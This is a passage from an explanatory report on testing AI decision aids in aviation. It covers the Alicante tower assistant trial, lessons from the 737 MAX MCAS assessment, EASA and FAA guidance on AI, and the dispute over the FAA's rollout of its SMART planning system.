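That ranking may underestimate the danger of missed alerts. It makes sense for a controller who is watching closely, because a missed alert leaves a sound routine in place and a false one puts a bad plan on the screen. But the group's table lists an unsafe landing sequence as a possible consequence of a missed alert, and Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers detected a conflict better with no aid than with an inaccurate one.

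The group also worried that growing traffic could trigger one new sequence after another, and suggested limiting each change to three strips. The controllers proposed using ISA only some of the time, to keep up their own skills. By the end of the day, the controllers and the manager responsible for ISA were confident that they could compensate for its failures and keep traffic safe. This was a prediction by four people who already knew the tool, and the group recommended testing it by deliberately introducing wrong output in a later simulation or in training.

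### The spring 2025 trial

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers each worked through a long scenario in a full-scope simulator of Alicante tower. They were 23 to 48 years old, with 3 to 17 years of experience. ISA ran on a laptop, and after some training the controllers could use or ignore it. Traffic peaked at 40 landings and take-offs an hour.

Afterwards, researchers interviewed the controllers about ISA's usefulness, accuracy and overall performance. They compared the answers with objectives drawn from EASA's guidance, such as whether ISA kept making suggestions after a controller had overridden it.

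All eight agreed that ISA adapted appropriately to their decisions. They found the explanations clear, and they particularly valued ISA as an extra safety net because its visual alerts drew attention to possible conflicts. They also had plenty of criticisms:

- ISA was somewhat conservative and sometimes inefficient, and it did not suit each controller's way of working.
- Changes to the order should stand out more, with sounds for critical warnings.
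- Updates lagged, and some explanations came too late to leave enough time to react.
- The meaning of the blinking and the exclamation marks was unclear.

The confusion about blinking is understandable because ISA uses it both to announce a new order and to warn that the controller may have made a mistake.

ISA's developers had hoped it would let controllers safely handle more aircraft, but Stroeve and colleagues rate its effect on efficiency as neutral. They consider the results promising for safety, though they report mainly controllers' opinions rather than counts of conflicts noticed or missed. Using ISA was also optional, so the trial doesn't cleanly compare working with it and without it.

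Letting controllers choose made the trial more realistic. Kirwan reports that controllers said they would probably use ISA when their workload was high. That is also when they have the least time to check it, so an error would matter most then.

The trial could reveal little about the accuracy of the landing estimates in real traffic, because it used simulated flights at Alicante and the developers had trained the model on simulated flights there too. If simulated aircraft slow down more predictably than real ones, the estimates could be accurate in training and in the trial but poor in service.

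### A distracted controller and a wrong estimate

In Stroeve and colleagues' scenario of a distracted controller, ISA moves a waiting departure ahead of an arrival, and the controller notices late. The published version gives no times, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose ISA predicts that the arrival will land in 180 seconds. The departure needs 80 seconds after clearance to leave the runway, and the arriving crew will go around if the runway is not clear 30 seconds before landing.

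1. ISA moves the departure to the top of the list, and the strips begin to blink. The controller is watching a vehicle near the runway.
2. After ten seconds the blinking stops.
3. After 45 seconds the controller looks back, sees the departure in first place and is briefly confused.
4. After 50 seconds the controller clears the departure for take-off. It will leave the runway at 130 seconds.

If the estimate was right, the arrival is still 50 seconds from landing at that point and nothing goes wrong. If the arrival actually lands at 140 seconds, the runway has to be clear by 110 seconds, and its crew goes around because it isn't.

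| Actual time until landing, when ISA changes the order | Latest clearance that avoids a go-around |
|---|---|
| 180 seconds (the estimate is right) | 70 seconds after the change |
| 140 seconds (40 seconds sooner than estimated) | 30 seconds after the change |
| 100 seconds (80 seconds sooner than estimated) | None |

Each second of error leaves the controller one second less to respond. With a 40-second error, a controller who responds within 30 seconds will never discover the error. With an 80-second error, even an immediate clearance leads to a go-around, so the controller has to reject the new order.

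A controller could catch the error by checking the radar and working out that an aircraft 5.5 nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots is about 140 seconds from landing, not 180. ISA also keeps recalculating and may reverse the change as the aircraft gets closer, although the lag that controllers complained about would use up some of the remaining time. If nobody notices and both aircraft continue, they could collide on the runway.

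Stroeve and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which ISA moves the arrival ahead and the controller disagrees and clears the departure anyway. The arrival may have to go around if ISA's estimate was right, but if it was wrong, the controller has used a gap that ISA would have wasted. How often controllers follow ISA in a trial would therefore be a poor measure of safety on its own.

### What the evaluation left out

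ISA has not undergone most of the emergency tests that DFKI lists among HAIKU's aims. In a separate safety review, an expert worked through 108 questions in under two hours. The review found that the team had not yet analysed declared fuel emergencies, hijackings or possible military activity.

Designers had discussed emergencies with controllers using static pictures of the display, and the HAZOP group had mentioned fuel shortages and medical emergencies. Venditti and colleagues also list an emergency marker among ISA's inputs, but they do not explain how it changes the order. An optimiser that aims to finish with the runway as early as possible would need an additional rule to give priority to an aircraft that is short of fuel.

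Nobody has tested whether controllers notice wrong advice. The team has also not checked the landing estimates against real traffic, including unusual winds and military aircraft. In the test grid, the evidence looks like this:

| | ISA right | ISA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routine situation | Eight controllers used ISA in busy traffic and gave their opinions | The HAZOP group discussed missed and false alerts, but nobody staged them |
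| Abnormal situation | The HAZOP group discussed a go-around, and designers discussed emergencies using static displays | No test with controllers |

The cells overlap somewhat. Some controllers in the trial commented on how ISA adapted when pilots did not follow instructions, which is a mildly abnormal condition. ISA may also have made errors during the sessions, but because any errors were unscripted, the team could not know in advance when one would occur or measure how each controller responded to the same error.

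Venditti and colleagues expected ISA to reach TRL 6 by the end of 2025. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that it has not reached that level and cannot yet move on to tests in real operations. They rate its safety as acceptable or tolerable, but are too uncertain to say which.

They recommend three further tests: giving controllers wrong advice in a simulator, running the landing model on data from real operations and unusual conditions, and using an agent-based simulation to estimate how often aircraft would enter the runway when they should not. They also suggest showing how certain ISA's advice is, and the developers accepted this suggestion.

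These tests would be most useful if the one on real traffic data came first. It would show which errors the landing model makes, so that the simulator trial could stage realistic ones. The trial would show how often controllers catch these errors, and the agent-based simulation could then use both results.

### A fuller trial

The following plan is an invented illustration, not a proposal by Stroeve and colleagues. It uses 24 controllers from Alicante and similar towers, none of whom took part in the earlier trials or the HAZOP. Each controller completes 20 runs of 15 minutes over two days, after three training runs.

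| Runs for each controller | Content | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary traffic, with ISA working correctly | Normal performance with ISA |
| 6 | Ordinary traffic, without ISA | Normal performance without ISA |
| 1 | An arrival will land 40 seconds sooner than ISA estimates, and ISA puts a departure ahead of it | Whether controllers catch wrong advice in routine traffic |
| 1 | A similar arrival and a waiting departure, without ISA | Whether controllers misjudge the gap anyway |
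| 1 | A crew declares a fuel emergency, and ISA correctly moves the flight to the front | Whether ISA helps in an abnormal situation |
| 1, always last | A military aircraft approaches unusually fast, and ISA wrongly puts a departure ahead of it | Whether controllers catch wrong advice in an abnormal situation |

This adds up to 480 runs, of which 384 (80%) are ordinary traffic. The order of the runs varies between controllers, but the last run is the same for all of them. If the landing model's worst errors in real traffic turn out to be closer to 20 seconds than 40, the team should stage errors of that size instead.

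In the four special runs, the team mainly measures whether the controller gives a clearance that leads to a go-around. It also records when the controller first acts on the problem. Supervisors decide beforehand what counts as a safe clearance, so that nobody has to judge afterwards whether a controller was just cautious or had spotted the error.

The pair of runs with the fast arrival would show whether ISA itself causes trouble, but only if the effect is large. Suppose ten controllers handle one of the two runs badly and the other well. At least nine of them would have to handle the run with ISA badly for the difference to be statistically significant, since a split of eight to two could easily be chance.

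The trial could give only a rough estimate of how often controllers act on wrong advice. If 4 of the 24 controllers did so in the routine run, the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 37%. If real traffic data also showed that the assistant gave wrong advice on 1 in 1,000 landings with a departure waiting, controllers would be expected to issue a bad clearance on between 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 2,700 of these landings. A busy airport could see several such clearances a year, though most would end in a go-around, not a collision.

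The test would leave other questions open. Two days are too short to show how controllers behave after months of good advice, when they may check less. The plan also doesn't include a hijacking, and controllers from other towers may do worse because they don't know Alicante. If all 24 handled the military aircraft safely, that would support ISA's use in that situation but provide little evidence about its use in a storm.

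The obvious objection to the simulation is the amount of work it takes. Stroeve and colleagues estimate that it took 90 days and eight people, compared with one day and seven people for the HAZOP. If all eight worked on it full time, that would be 720 person-days, almost ten times as much as the other six assessment methods combined, though the real figure was probably lower.

Preparing such a simulation and analysing the results can each take weeks or months, while running it takes about a week. With one simulator, the fuller trial would need 48 days of sessions instead of five. If preparation and analysis took no longer than before, the total would rise by about half, from 90 days to 133. Scripting the errors and analysing 480 runs would add more time. That is a lot for a research project, but a company that wants to put the tool into a working tower could justify it more easily.

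The HAIKU team could also have run a much smaller test by adding one 15-minute run with wrong advice to the end of each of the eight sessions. This would have taken two hours of simulator time, plus the work of scripting and analysing the runs. If half of all controllers would act on that advice, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the eight would have done so. If all eight had responded well, the result would have been much less conclusive, because the true failure rate could still have been as high as 31%.

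## What regulators require and what accidents have taught them

The Alicante assistant is a research prototype, so its developers could leave wrong advice out of their trial without justifying this to a regulator. A company must satisfy safety rules before putting such a tool into an airliner or a working control tower. Most of those rules predate AI, but they already call for evidence about more than routine operation.

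### Rules that predate AI

The two rules that matter most for the cockpit of a large airliner are 25.1302 and 25.1309. They have the same numbers in Europe's certification specifications (CS) and the US federal regulations (FAR).

Under 25.1302, a manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task that goes with the equipment's intended function, including tasks that arise after a failure. The equipment must behave predictably and allow pilots to intervene. Where practicable, it must also help them manage errors "reasonably expected in service", a phrase GAMA borrows for its error analysis.

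25.1309 deals mainly with failures. The manufacturer rates each failure by its effect, and worse effects have to be rarer.

| Rating | Effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher workload | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | So much workload that pilots may not do their tasks accurately, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
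| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

Nobody can demonstrate the last of these figures by flying. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, more than the world's airliners fly in 30 years. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts. For software, they rely on a strict development process that traces the code back to written requirements. That process doesn't transfer well to machine learning, because a learned model's behavior comes from data rather than written requirements. Werner and colleagues therefore consider the existing software standards insufficient for AI-based systems.

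The ratings also depend on how pilots respond. A fault may be rated major if the crew notices and corrects it within seconds, but could be catastrophic if they misread it. The manufacturer has to assume how the crew will respond, and that assumption helps determine how much protection the design needs.

In air traffic control, the organisation that runs the service usually assesses its own changes, and a regulator oversees the assessment. Under European Union Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider must assess any change to its "functional system", which means people, procedures and equipment together. Human-in-the-loop simulations test roughly the same combination. The provider must also say in advance what it will monitor after the change.

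European assessors commonly examine a change under normal, abnormal and failure conditions. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, uses this division. Normal conditions are those the service meets day to day. Abnormal conditions are unusual events outside the system, such as severe weather or a closed airport, and failure conditions are faults within the system.

This is a good basis for testing an AI tool, but an assessor who treats each heading separately can miss a combination. For the imagined conflict-prediction tool, the emergency descent would appear under "abnormal" and a missed conflict under "failure". The assessor could then overlook that the descent causes the miss and that the controller will face both at once.

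### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most important recent lesson about assumptions of how pilots will respond comes from two crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new function called MCAS, which was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

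On both flights that sensor gave a false reading. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on how Boeing had assessed this kind of failure, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Its account runs roughly as follows:

1. Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and rated this as "major" in normal flight.
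2. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary.
3. Boeing checked the assumption with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have moved it.
4. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other alerts that such a reading sets off.

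On the accident flights, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column from shortly after take-off, and the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Each of these problems has its own checklist, and the crews had to work out what was wrong while the nose kept going down. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the first accident. They landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault in airline service crashed, although Boeing had assumed in its assessment that an ordinary crew would cope.

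Boeing's test was reasonable for the narrow question of whether pilots can counteract an unexpected movement of the tail, but a team testing an AI tool could easily make the same kind of simplification. Suppose an aircraft transmits a false altitude, which makes the imagined conflict-prediction tool miss a conflict and also appears on the controller's screen. If the test team only deletes the tool's warning and leaves the screen correct, the controller can catch the error by looking at the radar. In service, that check would fail too. The team has to introduce the fault at its source so that the test includes all of its effects.

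A test can also produce a warning sign that doesn't lead to a design change. The US House committee that investigated the MAX reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond in about four seconds. One slow response doesn't show how long pilots take on average, but it was a good reason to test more of them.

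### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure, on the MAX and on other airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, with help from human factors experts.

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The new version compares two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated that training with airline pilots of varied experience.

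In December 2020 the US Congress passed an aircraft certification law that directed the FAA to require safety assessments with realistic pilot response times. GAMA's guidance on error analysis and on choosing test pilots came out of the same effort. These changes make it harder to base a safety rating on untested assumptions about the crew, but they do not specify how many crews a manufacturer must test.

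### What EASA asks of AI tools

EASA's March 2024 concept paper contains separate objectives for normal and abnormal operations. Objective HF-05, in the section on human-AI teaming, covers complex situations in normal operations. The AI system should be able to recognise a suboptimal plan, argue for a better one and deal with the person's rejection of its proposal.

HF-06 is the counterpart for abnormal operations. The system should identify the problem and share its diagnosis, including the root cause, how to resolve the problem and the consequences for the operation. It should also consider the person's counterarguments.

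A cockpit assistant might meet HF-05 by suggesting a descent that saves fuel. To meet HF-06 after a hydraulic failure, it would explain which pump failed, which brakes the crew has lost and which airports still have a long enough runway. But an assistant that fluently explains the wrong fault would appear to have these useful abilities too. A developer who demonstrates HF-06 only with correct diagnoses will not learn whether the crew can reject a false one.

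The concept paper also covers failures of the AI system itself. The system should diagnose the failure, tell the user, propose a solution and help carry it out, and developers should keep logs for later analysis. This works best for failures that the system can detect, such as a lost data feed. If a model gives a wrong output with high confidence on an unfamiliar input, nothing may trigger the diagnosis.

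EASA suggests extra protection against risks that remain after development and testing, such as monitoring the AI's output and, if necessary, shutting the AI off and falling back on a traditional system. The backup has to differ from the main system in the relevant way, unlike the identical backup in the UK flight-planning failure.

Developers should also record data while the tool is in service and use it for a continuous safety assessment. EASA asks them to set target values and thresholds so that they can tell whether the design assumptions still hold.

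The concept paper sets initial limits on critical uses. Aircraft engineers grade the rigour of software development by the effects an error could contribute to, from A for catastrophic through B for hazardous and C for major. EASA expected to restrict applications with AI components in grades A or B, or the equivalent grades for air traffic software, until the industry had more experience. EASA also ruled out lowering the grade of a part inside an AI component on the grounds that other parts provide protection.

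Limiting critical uses is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the earlier rating. If a developer assumes that pilots will quickly notice and correct a wrong output, the failure may be rated only "major" and the component permitted. The MCAS failure that caused both crashes was rated "major". The limit therefore protects people only if somebody has tested the assumption about pilots with all the alerts that would accompany the failure.

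EASA describes the 2024 objectives as usable but not definitive guidance. Even so, EASA notes in its AI roadmap that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

### The proposed European specifications

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into formal specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and, EASA says, should "maintain the current level of safety". It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist or cooperate with people.

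EASA's proposed general framework for AI is not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported from EASA's autumn 2026 conference that the public comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the framework to individual parts of aviation.

That second proposal could matter more for abnormal conditions. A general standard can require developers to consider them, but it can hardly list the relevant ones for every tool, such as a blocked runway for a tower assistant or an engine fire for a cockpit assistant. Until the specifications are final, developers have to work from the existing rules, the concept papers and any special conditions for their project.

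### The FAA's two roles

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles instead of detailed objectives like EASA's. It favours working within existing aviation rules and starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. A fixed model is easier to test because pilots will use the same version that passed the test.

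The FAA both operates and regulates air traffic control. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the service and assesses its own changes under the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), with oversight from a separate FAA office. Assessors identify hazards, rate the risk and record the result in a safety document. The established FAA method also has them consider the state of the system, such as whether equipment is on backup power. Although a new air traffic tool never goes through aircraft certification, it should therefore have a written assessment that covers more than clear weather with all equipment working.

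### SMART's rapid expansion

SMART, the FAA's AI-supported planning system, has made these assessments a political issue. The FAA began using it on 21 September 2026 for traffic around the three main Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* described a plan to begin with high-level en route airspace and expand as the FAA validated the process.

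Lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use of SMART, but the FAA extended the system to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November, after 50 days. By then, according to FAA figures reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

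Those figures measure efficiency and come from fewer than four flights a day. They don't show how the recommendations turned out in bad weather or how many others the staff rejected. The 50 days also fell after the summer thunderstorm season and before most of the winter storms.

As of early December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published any results from testing SMART in storms, system outages or emergencies, though it may have run such tests. In October it said it was still testing the system and training employees, according to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*.

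This kind of software is likely to encounter storms. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists faster recovery from weather and congestion among the benefits. The FAA also plans to use its wider flow-management system to route flights around severe weather. For a tool with that purpose, an ordinary thunderstorm is arguably routine, and the abnormal condition would be a badly wrong forecast or a weather feed that stops.

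### The case for and against SMART

The FAA mainly argues that SMART only helps people plan. Specialists send its scheduling recommendations to the national command center, which passes them to local facilities, whose leaders can accept or decline them. FAA staff review every recommendation. The software cannot control an aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

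A strong argument against treating SMART like a collision-avoidance system is that people usually have minutes or hours to question a planning recommendation, and the most likely result of a bad one is a delay. The FAA also reasonably argues that poor planning carries its own risks, since airlines and controllers now often discover a conflict between plans when flights are already taxiing or airborne.

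A bad plan can still affect safety. Suppose SMART recommends sending 40 flights through a gap between two storms, and the gap closes early. Controllers then have to find new routes for all 40 at once in airspace that is already crowded, which makes them much busier and more likely to miss something. The FAA connects the plan to separation in its fact sheet, stating that controllers keep aircraft apart and "SMART helps them do that."

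In October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART while it answered questions about SMART's accuracy in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety assessment and whether it had shortened any review to meet the launch date. A week before the request, one signatory, Representative Don Beyer, told a reporter that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

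On 24 November, two weeks after the nationwide expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote again. They called SMART "largely untested" and said they had received no substantive information showing that it had been properly validated. They asked what data the FAA had used, and how air traffic control would continue if SMART failed. They also cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

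"Largely untested" may be too strong, because some tests may be unpublished. The lawmakers' question about outages is harder to dismiss, because human review can't help when an outage leaves no recommendation to review. The outcome then depends on whether planners can quickly return to their old methods and how long their last good plan remains usable. NATS teams disagreed about this when their flight-planning software stopped in 2023.

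On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Officials traced the failure to aging equipment and ruled out SMART as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The FAA noted that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The outage is therefore not evidence against SMART, but it would be useful to know what SMART recommended that evening, when thousands of flight schedules had just become wrong, and whether anyone followed its recommendations.

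Some critics object to the priorities as well as the testing. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports the view that the $875 million programme will not solve bigger problems in air traffic control. The International Federation of Airworthiness contrasts SMART with ACAS X, which entered service after 15 years of research and verification. But SMART is a planning aid and should not have to meet the same standard as ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend with seconds to spare. The FAA could quickly meet a much lower standard by replaying the worst storm days of the past few years through SMART, comparing the recommendations with what happened, and running a drill in which the system goes down during the evening rush.

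### What pilots' and controllers' organisations want

The main pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), set out their demands in a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which covers AI in general, not SMART. They want AI to offer pilots options with a stated level of confidence, never a fixed outcome, and pilots to be able to override any automation that uses an AI system's output. They also want AI held to the same certification standards as other aircraft systems.

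They also worry that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) may stop responding, or may invent an answer without making this clear to the user. This is a reason to test how the system behaves at the moment routine conditions end.

Some of their demands are harder to apply. They consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how the system reaches its decisions. Read strictly, that would exclude most neural networks from the cockpit. A regulator might instead accept such a network for a limited task, with thorough testing and an independent monitor. Offering options also doesn't remove the risk of overreliance. *Beyond Recommendations* raises the possibility that highlighting alone steers pilots.

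The two groups reject efforts to promote trust in AI, which they call a "branding exercise", and argue that trust should follow from certification, understanding and training. The experiments on overreliance support them, since a pilot who trusts a tool because of its reputation has no better idea of when to check it.

Controllers' organisations take a similar view. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations promotes what it calls joint cognitive human-machine systems, in which designers treat the controller and the software as a single system. In the United States, much of the dispute over SMART concerns consultation. The October letter asked whether the FAA had consulted the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, and what training staff had received. Its signatories had heard that some frontline workers learned of the launch only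 days beforehand, or not at all.

They also asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation once local leaders have accepted it. If not, the FAA's assurance that people remain in charge applies more to the facility's managers than to the controller handling the traffic.

### Gradual introduction and monitoring in service

A cautious operator introduces a tool in stages. The operator may first run it on live traffic with its output hidden from controllers, so that engineers can compare its predictions with what happens. Controllers might then use it at one centre during quiet hours, before wider use. Each stage limits how many flights a fault can affect and gives people time to learn how the tool behaves.

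Monitoring in service can also reveal things that a simulator trial cannot. Real traffic contains combinations of events that no scenario writer thought of. Over months, an operator can see whether controllers check the tool less as they grow used to it, whether its predictions get worse when airlines bring in a new type of aircraft, and how often it raises false alarms in real use.

This approach is weakest in rare conditions. If an emergency descent through other traffic occurs on one flight in a million, and controllers using the conflict-prediction tool fail to separate the aircraft in 10% of these cases, there would be one failure per 10 million flights.

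| Introduction | Flights a day | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| One control centre | 5,000 | About 5.5 years |
| Nationwide | 45,000 | About 7 months |

A six-month introduction at the single centre would cover 900,000 flights and have about a 91% chance of recording no such failure. The operator could then expand the tool nationwide in good faith and encounter the failure within the year. A more cautious introduction exposes the tool to fewer rare conditions, so a clean record from a small one is weak evidence of how the tool handles them. Monitoring would eventually reveal the problem, but only because two aircraft had come dangerously close to each other.

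In a simulator trial, by contrast, 24 controllers who each face the emergency descent once provide as many cases as 24 million flights, with nobody at risk. If the true failure rate is 10%, there is a 92% chance that at least one controller fails. Operators therefore need both kinds of evidence, and they need the simulator evidence before the tool goes into use.

Monitoring also depends on what the operator records. A log of accidents and near-collisions leaves out the wrong predictions that controllers corrected, which are far more common and give an earlier warning. The log of a tool like Alicante's assistant doesn't show whether the controller saw a change, so the operator would also need gaze tracking or follow-up questions to find out.

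That kind of recording is sensitive. ECA and IFALPA want developers to use data from pilots and other staff only with their collective consent, and they warn against using eye tracking or heart-rate monitoring for surveillance. Apart from the question of rights, controllers who expect a recording to count against them may report fewer of their own mistakes, and the operator would then lose some of its best evidence.

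The operator should decide before launch what result would make it withdraw the tool, because it will face more pressure to explain away poor results once airlines depend on the tool. It also has to treat each retrained model as partly new, because an update can remove a safeguard, as the 2021 rewrite of the UK's flight-planning software did.
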